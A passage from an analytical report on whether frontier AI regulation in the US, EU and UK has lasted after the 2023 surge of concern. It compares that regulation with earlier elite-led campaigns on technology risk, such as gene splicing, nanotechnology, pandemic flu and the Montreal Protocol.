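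The order may still have discouraged states from passing new laws. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI legislation by 1 July 2026, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. He is cautious about the cause because ten of the states without new laws were still in session. He also found no simple pattern in broadband funding. States that had not legislated were due more on average ($921 million against $742 million), consistent with a fear of losing it, but the difference would reverse if California passed a law.

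The frontier laws themselves fared well after Trump's order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois's Republicans voted for audits five months after the order. The Illinois votes are better evidence of support than anything from 2023, when Republicans who backed frontier rules were not defying a president of their own party. In July, Babwah Brennen was still unsure how the administration would respond to the states. A successful lawsuit would change the outlook, particularly for the many legislatures waiting to see whether the existing laws survive.

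### Delay and enforcement in Europe

The EU has also reconsidered parts of the AI Act. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce those in August 2026 as planned.

The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which officials had drafted before ChatGPT, but kept to the timetable for the rules on general-purpose AI, which negotiators added in 2023. This counts against the view that the surge had no lasting effect. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and companies had already been subject to the general-purpose rules for almost a year, which made those rules harder to postpone.

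The Commission has not announced a fine against any model provider, but this means very little after only a few months. It took more than two years to issue the first fine under its law on large online platforms, which it began enforcing in August 2023. That fine, against X, came in December 2025. If there is still no fine or formal investigation of a model provider by the end of 2028, it will be reasonable to suspect that the Commission lacks the will to use its powers. Besides issuing fines, it can restrict a model or order a provider to withdraw it, which no American state's frontier law allows.

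California's rules will be hard to judge from outside. From January 2027, the state's emergency agency must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the data will be anonymized and aggregated. A report of no incidents could mean that companies were careful, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that nobody reported the incidents that occurred.

### Why companies support the lighter laws

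Anthropic backed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI backed Illinois's law, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The rest of the industry was less enthusiastic. TechNet, an association of technology executives, wanted changes to SB 53 and objected that Illinois's auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

Patashnik's work on reforms suggests that a law is more likely to last if companies support it. But the leading developers had safety frameworks before California required them, so SB 53 cost them little, and repealing it would save them little. Illinois's audits are a better test of company support because they require new spending and give outsiders access to the company. OpenAI's support for the audits is some evidence that they will last, though the company's president helped fund the super PAC that opposed Bores.

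Companies also have a practical reason to favour similar state laws. State legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". A developer that follows the strictest of them can sell everywhere with one set of documents, and can offer the same documents to Congress as the basis for a federal law that overrides state laws.

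The companies' support therefore protects the duty to publish a framework much better than it would protect stricter rules, such as the limits on release that both California and New York dropped.

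## How much support was lost when governments changed course?

While California, New York and Illinois were writing frontier laws, the US government dropped its main rule on frontier models and Britain put off the one it had promised. Leicht's explanation is that these governments had little support to lose. The leading supporters of 2023 are few enough to check individually, and hardly any clearly changed their minds. Most of the Americans left office with Biden, while several Europeans stayed but turned to other subjects.

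### What happened to the supporters

A supporter who changes their mind can become an opponent. One who leaves office may still agree with the policy but can no longer sign or block anything. One who stays in office but has other priorities can return to the subject if events warrant it.

Sam Altman came closest to a real change of mind. In 2025, two years after recommending licences for the most capable models, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His company's interests may have changed more than his view of the danger, since OpenAI by then had much more revenue to lose from a delay.

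Kraus names two politicians. Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, signed a major state AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal ban on most such laws. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act. But Colorado's law mainly aims to protect consumers, and a pause is much less than a repeal, so neither man clearly turned against rules for frontier models. Cédric O is a stronger case. He was France's digital minister in spring 2022, when the country proposed duties for general-purpose models, but by 2023 he was campaigning for lighter rules as a co-founder of Mistral.

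A change of tone can also be mistaken for a change of mind. Air Street Press contrasts Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress about biological risks with his optimistic 15,000-word essay from 2024. But he signed the employees' letter of 2026, and his company became the largest known donor to candidates who favoured regulation.

Support fell in Washington mostly because supporters left office. Biden, his advisers and Romney had all gone by the day Trump took over. Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office before Prabhakar, was at a think tank when she criticised the repeal of Biden's order, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

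Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the European Commission but changed her emphasis. In September 2023 she quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. In February 2025 she announced a €200 billion investment fund for European AI, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission still applied the AI Act's rules for frontier models on schedule, so the policy continued after she lost interest. The US Senate did not pass John Thune's AI accountability bill in 2025, even though he was majority leader.

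### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 had one strong duty for the developers of frontier models. As printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), it gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to. The company had to keep the government informed about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from interference;
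- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself.

Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though that speed is a theoretical maximum.

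Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages of physical goods and that parts of the order exceeded Biden's authority. A court might have agreed, so the duty was not entirely secure even under a president who supported it.

The rest of the order mostly gave work to the government itself. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 actions assigned to over 50 agencies. On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, all on schedule. The White House was praising its own work a week before an election, but most of the reports and guidance it listed were public.

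### What ended and what continued

| Part of the work | Position in January 2025 | After Trump revoked the order |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, weights and safety tests | In force, and companies had reported | Lapsed at once |
| Reports on large computing clusters | In force, and companies had reported | Lapsed at once |
| Permanent rule requiring quarterly reports | Proposed in September 2024 | Caught by a freeze on unfinished rules |
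| Technical guidance on frontier models | Published | Stayed in place unless an agency replaced it |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | In force | Rewritten in April 2025, with some risk checks kept |
| Screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | Framework finished | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
| Safety institute's tests of new models | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Continued under a new name |

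Biden's staff counted the institute's tests among the order's achievements, but the tests were separate from it. The freeze on new rules came from another of Trump's first-day measures, which Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes as normal after a change of president. Three days later, Trump ordered the review of the agencies' work. According to the Federal Register, he also told the budget office to revise its rules on how agencies use and buy AI "as necessary", which was milder than telling it to abolish them.

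Part of the legal basis also survived. Biden had used an existing national emergency over cyberattacks to seek rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. In March 2025, Trump told Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) that the emergency remained in effect. A later president could therefore seek the same rules without declaring a new emergency.

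Several observers concluded that the revocation had removed very little. The law firm Mintz (2025) called it partly symbolic because agencies had already created more than 60 studies, reports, guidance documents and councils. The Council on Foreign Relations saw "little substantive impact". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told reporters that the work under the order was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it.

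The count of tasks is right, but the tasks were not equally important. The reporting duty was the part of the order that required frontier developers to tell the government about their models, and Biden had meant it to continue. By May 2025, the Congressional Research Service noted, analysts had identified just one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3, which came out the month after Trump revoked the order. The duty had already applied to companies' plans, but it ended just as finished models began to reach the threshold. The companies and the government kept the reports confidential, so it is also hard to say how useful they had been.

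### A list of 78 measures

Trump revoked 77 other orders and actions along with Biden's AI order, according to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025). The AI order is listed 59th in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), between orders on COVID-19 vaccination and on violence in the West Bank. The introduction criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

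Trump's revocation of the AI order is poor evidence that its support was shallow, because he revoked orders with large movements behind them on the same day. These included orders on climate change, workers' pay and racial equity, which environmental groups, unions and civil-rights organisations had supported for years. Those organisations had millions of members, but Trump could ignore them because most were allied with the other party. The earlier rough estimate that such an early end multiplies the odds of shallow support by 11 is therefore much too high for this case.

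An order could also survive without an established base of support. Trump's list of revocations includes 67 of the 162 executive orders Biden signed. Some of the other 95 had already expired, but Trump could have revoked the rest just as easily. Biden had signed one of them, meant to speed up the building of data centres, just a week earlier, so it had had no time to gain defenders. Trump told reporters that it sounded like something he would like, and kept it until he issued his own version six months later.

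The reaction to the revocation is better evidence of thin support. Leicht noticed how few Democrats defended Biden's record on AI. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale and was in Washington for the inauguration, told reporters that he strongly agreed with parts of the revoked order and declined to say what was harmful about it. He still praised the new administration, evidently having decided that the policy wasn't worth a quarrel with the president.

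### The bill Britain has not introduced

Britain's main parties had not campaigned against frontier rules, so it is a clearer case of what happens when a policy simply loses priority. Sunak's government had left AI to existing regulators, guided by five principles without statutory force. Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new government said it would seek to establish such regulation. The commitment to legislate therefore became stronger after Sunak lost office.

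More than two years later, the government had not introduced the bill. Kraus described continuing delays in August 2025, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A separate bill in the House of Lords would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and accredit independent auditors, but such bills rarely pass without ministers' support.

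Labour had won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the Commons, so Parliament was not the obstacle. Ministers also still acknowledged the danger in public. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But in January 2025 the government published a plan to spread the use of AI that mentioned regulators' duty to promote growth. Kraus suggests that governments outside the United States may have another reason to hesitate, because leaders who want to calm relations with Trump may avoid AI policies he dislikes.

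Thin public support explains the missing British bill better than it explains Trump's revocation. To pass a new law, ministers would have had to find parliamentary time and put up with complaints from companies, and few voters would have rewarded them for it. Low public interest was less of a threat to the British institute, which would continue unless somebody decided to close it.

### Why anyone wanted to change course

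Four other explanations of the retreat are common.

- The 2024 election gave power to a party that had promised to repeal Biden's order, with support from technology investors such as Marc Andreessen.
- Safety advocates made mistakes, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, admits in his article for RUSI that he and many others underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.
- The worst predicted harms had not arrived by the end of 2024, when Air Street Press observed that fakes had not wrecked any major election and that AI agents were still too unreliable for most sophisticated crimes.
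- Competition with China made safety rules look costly, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed investors with its R1 model.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 can't have caused Trump to revoke Biden's AI order, because both happened on the same day and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. Trump's election can't explain France's change of position either, since France changed course before it. But Andreessen was already warning about China in the summer of 2024, so rivalry with China may have influenced the Republican campaign before R1 appeared.

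These explanations concern what politicians stood to gain from a reversal, whereas a thin base of support reduces what they stand to lose. If they have almost nothing to lose, a small gain is enough to motivate a reversal. Trump could keep a campaign promise and please investors by revoking Biden's order, and he risked few votes by doing so. Leicht's account therefore explains why the American reversal was easy, but at least one of the other explanations is needed to show why Trump wanted it.

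Companies have more reason to lobby against a rule if they expect little resistance. The order's close association with one administration also made it an easy target for the other party. Broader support that included some Republicans might have kept the repeal out of the Republican platform.

Trump himself later turned his attention to frontier models. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials are to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Companies are asked to let the government examine those models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to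 a model with advanced hacking abilities, a power that Biden had not claimed in his order.

Trump's new order focuses more on security than on the wider dangers Biden's order covered, and participation is voluntary. But Trump issued it more than sixteen months after Biden's advisers had left, so the government's interest in testing frontier models no longer depended on them. New supporters on the right may have contributed to that interest, since Bannon and his allies had asked Trump in May for compulsory tests.

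Those supporters could not protect the stronger version. Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier outline had asked companies for 90 days of access, but the administration abandoned its previous draft after companies complained of overregulation. Two weeks later, Trump signed an order that asked for 30 days and barred agencies from requiring companies to get a licence or clearance for their AI products.

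## What happened to earlier technology-risk campaigns led by elites?

Since the 1970s, American scientists and officials have warned about gene splicing, nanotechnology and experiments that make viruses more dangerous before most voters had heard of these risks. The government's planning for an influenza pandemic concerned a natural threat, but it belongs with these cases because politicians took it up before any pandemic had begun. Attention faded in all four cases, but each had some effect that lasted at least ten years.

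### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another, making recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create a new disease, and in 1973 a group of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. In July 1974 an Academy committee publicly called for a halt to many of the experiments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They concluded that the work could go on under strict rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued those rules as guidelines in June 1976.

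The public became alarmed only after the scientists had spoken up. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had barely covered recombinant DNA printed scare headlines after Asilomar, and Senator Ted Kennedy held hearings two months later. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something might crawl out of a Harvard laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT suspended their riskier experiments while a citizens' board investigated. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

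A federal law then looked likely. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Some would have stopped the research until the government had assessed the risks, and others would have licensed laboratories. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978 but neither reached the floor.

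One obstacle was a dispute over preemption. The House bill would have overridden stricter local rules, while Kennedy wanted towns to keep them. A similar dispute later divided Obernolte and Trahan over frontier AI. Researchers also lobbied hard. The Harvard Crimson reported that a senior House Democrat asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 scientists at a 1977 conference signed a letter against Kennedy's version. By then several of the biologists who had first raised the alarm thought they had overstated the danger.

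The guidelines outlasted the bills. At first they bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. NIH loosened them in 1978 and twice in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted most work with the laboratory strain of bacteria that about 80 per cent of studies used. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore and a colleague wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but Johnson reports that NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept them compulsory for any institution with NIH funding.

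Laboratories that wanted NIH funding still had to follow the guidelines ten years after NIH issued them, and also in the 2020s. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had chosen guidelines over regulations because officials could revise them more easily as the evidence changed. That flexibility is probably why the guidelines survived, since few researchers had a reason to fight rules that NIH loosened whenever the risk looked smaller. But it also left the policy much weaker than the one the scientists had asked for in 1974.

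### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that tiny self-copying machines might one day escape human control. The ETC Group, a small campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on nanomaterials, and in Britain Prince Charles took an interest. In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering moved the debate towards a more ordinary danger, that very small particles might be toxic. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea of runaway machines in 1986, also played down that danger in 2004.

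Few voters were involved in these earlier campaigns. In a 2006 poll by Peter D. Hart Research, about seven in ten Americans said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

Some of the warnings nevertheless influenced legislation. The U.S. Senate took up a nanotechnology bill by unanimous consent in November 2003, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required research into ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a one-time study of whether the country needed safeguards against self-replicating machines. But it placed no duties on companies, and its main purpose was to promote the technology. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies,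 including $25 million (0.7 per cent) for the Environmental Protection Agency.

Safety research still grew for a decade. The government spent $48 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2007, or 3.4 per cent of its nanotechnology budget, and $110 million in 2012, or 5.9 per cent (Sargent, 2013, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*). Spending rose even though the act's funding authority had run out in 2008. The House voted 407 to 6 to renew it that year and approved another renewal in 2009, but the Senate acted on neither, and Congress had still not renewed the act by December 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Agencies kept receiving money because Congress can fund a programme in its yearly budget without renewing the authorisation.

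The safety work later shrank. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) lists $54 million for "responsible development" in 2024, or 2.4 per cent of the total. For 2026 the administration proposed $15.5 million, or 1.1 per cent. That would cut responsible development by 71 per cent and the whole programme by 36 per cent. The categories have changed since 2012, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones, but the 2024 and 2026 figures use the same category. The institute that studies dangers to workers would lose all its nanotechnology funding.

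The safety budget was secure while it could grow as part of a programme that universities, companies and both parties wanted, but it had few defenders of its own when an administration began making cuts. The act's requirement that the government publish its spending on these concerns every year has proved harder to remove, so the decline is easy to see.

### Pandemic influenza

On 1 November 2005, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a possible pandemic. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, later recalled that Bush had read John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza that summer and told his staff to make a plan. But the policy was not Bush's idea alone. Congress had paid for extra vaccine capacity since 2004, and PBS reported that the Senate had adopted a $7.9 billion package the week before his request.

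No large organisation was campaigning for a pandemic plan, although voters had reasons to worry about the country's readiness. A factory failure in October 2004 had cut off half the national supply of injectable flu vaccine, Hurricane Katrina had struck in August 2005, and a deadly strain of bird flu was spreading from Asia to Europe.

Congress approved $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June, about 85 per cent of what Bush had requested. Then the money almost stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) gives the sums that Congress set aside for the health department's work on pandemic flu:

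| Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |

The fall of 98 per cent exaggerates the loss of interest. The department had always planned to spread the 2006 money over several years, and it may have spent more on flu from its general budget. In 2007 Congress passed a bill that would have added $625 million, but Bush vetoed it because of a dispute about the Iraq war. Even so, nearly all the money Congress had supplied was emergency funding, which ends unless Congress votes for it again.

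The more durable part was the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 2006. It created a senior health post for emergencies and an agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), to pay companies to develop vaccines and drugs that they could not otherwise sell at a profit. Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019, perhaps partly because it was tested early. The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, the first since 1968 (Lister and Redhead, 2009, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*).

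When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the agency and the laws were more useful than the supplies. Officials had handed out tens of millions of masks from the national stockpile in 2009 and never fully replaced them, but BARDA could sign vaccine contracts within weeks. Barack Obama's staff had also set up a White House pandemic office after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but Trump's national security adviser merged it into other teams in 2018 without needing a vote.

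### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that researchers can learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 two teams reported making bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Some scientists thought the risk of an accident outweighed anything the experiments could teach. Their case grew stronger in the summer of 2014, when federal laboratories admitted mishandling anthrax, bird flu and old vials of smallpox. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group to demand limits, and that October the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

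Most Americans had probably never heard of the subject. Congress did not write the pause into law, and NIH soon let several of the affected projects resume. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals before funding them. The review panel examined only a handful of projects over the next few years, partly because officials at the funding agencies decided which proposals to send to it.

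The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had objected to a similar arrangement in the 1970s, calling it a conflict of interest for NIH to regulate the gene-splicing research it paid for. His objection made little difference to the earlier guidelines, since no accident discredited them. It mattered much more after COVID-19, when many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received some American money. In an Economist/YouGov poll of March 2023, two thirds of Americans thought the virus had come from a laboratory, though scientists still disagree about its origin.

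The campaign to restrict dangerous gain-of-function research began among epidemiologists, but Republican politicians became its loudest supporters. In December 2022 Congress restricted health department funding for research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had replaced it.

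Ten years after the first pause, the government had more ambitious rules than in 2014 but no settled system. Except for the foreign funding restriction, the policy rested on executive decisions, so each new administration could rewrite it. Few people benefited regularly from the rules, which burdened researchers, and those who wanted stricter limits mostly worked outside the agencies that applied them.

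### A mass movement and a treaty

The nuclear freeze campaign is a useful control because it had the mass support that these campaigns lacked. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for disarmament in New York on 12 June 1982, and voters approved the freeze in nearly every state that put it on the ballot that year. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea in October. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and the campaign had lost most of its momentum by the mid-1980s. The historian Lawrence Wittner nevertheless credits the wider anti-nuclear movement with pushing Reagan towards negotiation, which led to a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles.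 The movement may therefore have changed policy even though neither country adopted a freeze.

Experts and diplomats drove the other control, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols in the 1970s, but no mass movement negotiated the treaty. The treaty first required governments to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and governments later agreed to phase them out completely. With a two-thirds vote, members can tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. The treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it, and a fund set up in 1990 helps poorer members pay for substitutes. DuPont,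 the largest producer, at first fought regulation but backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Every country in the United Nations has since ratified the Protocol.

### What separated the cases that lasted

A campaign's origin doesn't reliably predict whether it will last. Specialists began the Montreal Protocol and the gene-splicing guidelines, which lasted, but a specialist also proposed the nuclear freeze, which didn't. Popular support is also a poor predictor, since the freeze had by far the most support but changed the law least.

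The more durable measures gave someone a continuing reason to keep them, as Patashnik's account of lasting reforms would predict. Universities that followed the NIH guidelines could receive grants, BARDA's contracts paid for factories and research, and companies that made CFC substitutes needed the treaty to create their market. Nanotechnology safety work had such support only indirectly, through the larger research programme, and shrank when that programme came under pressure. One-off funding was the least durable. Bush's flu budget had no automatic successor, and nuclear groups had no replacement ready for all of MacArthur's grants.

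Being able to change a rule also helped, if the people bound by it trusted whoever was changing it. NIH relaxed its rules in response to new evidence and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs, both without starting a new political fight. Gain-of-function policy was just as easy to revise, but scientists disagreed about the danger and politicians distrusted the agency in charge, so each revision reopened the dispute.

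The gene-splicing guidelines survived for decades without a statute, which counts against treating the failed bills of 1977 and 1978 as proof that the concern was shallow. But laboratories had to follow the guidelines to get funding that nearly every academic laboratory in the field wanted. Without that financial leverage, a legal basis mattered more, as the different fates of BARDA and the White House pandemic office suggest.

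| Case | Who started it | Public concern at the time | What entered law or budgets | Left after ten years | Who gained from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biologists | High for a few years, strongest in university towns | Conditions on grants, some local laws | Lighter rules, still compulsory with NIH funding | Universities that wanted grants and one standard |
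| Nanotechnology, 2000–04 | Technologists, a campaign group, scientific academies | Very low | Research act without duties for companies | Safety research at more than double its 2007 level, later cut | Researchers |
| Pandemic flu, 2005–06 | President, senators, health officials | Some, after vaccine shortages and Katrina | $6.1 billion and a preparedness act | Agency and act, but little dedicated money | Vaccine companies, health agencies |
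| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Scientists, White House | Very low until COVID-19 | Funding pause, then executive review | Stricter policy, rewritten by each administration | Few, apart from politicians after 2020 |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Arms-control researcher, then mass groups | Very high | Non-binding House resolution | No freeze, possibly some influence on treaties | Peace groups, with no benefit written into law |
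| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists, diplomats | Moderate | Binding treaty, later a fund | Much stricter limits | Makers of substitutes, poorer members |
| Frontier AI, 2023 | Heads of government, executives, advisers | Wide worry, low priority | Executive order, pledges, new public bodies, a frontier tier in the EU's law | Unknown until 2033; by late 2026 the order was gone, but the bodies and the EU's rules remained | Institute staff, auditors, companies that want uniform rules |

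### How far the comparison can be trusted

Historians already knew how these six campaigns ended, and that affects which cases get compared. They seldom write about warnings that led to no conference, bill or agency, so failed campaigns are probably far more common than this set suggests. Choosing other cases would also have given a different picture. NASA's search for dangerous asteroids began with a small group of astronomers, won legal backing from Congress and grew for decades. The campaign for a federal ban on human cloning had the president's support and won House votes in 2001 and 2003 but never produced a law.

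With only six cases, it is easy to find a pattern by accident. If each campaign had simply lasted or failed, a trait assigned by coin flip would match all six outcomes one time in 64. Checking ten such traits would give about a 15 per cent chance of at least one perfect match, and a historian can easily think of more than ten. The outcomes are also less clear than "lasted" or "failed". Nanotechnology safety looked like a success in 2013 but much less so in 2026, and the flu plan looked better in 2009 than in 2020, when hospitals ran short of masks.

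A fairer test would start from a list of cases chosen without regard to their results, such as every warning about a new technology that a national academy of sciences issued between 1970 and 2010. Researchers could record who gained from each proposed measure and how officials could change it, and only then look up which measures survived.
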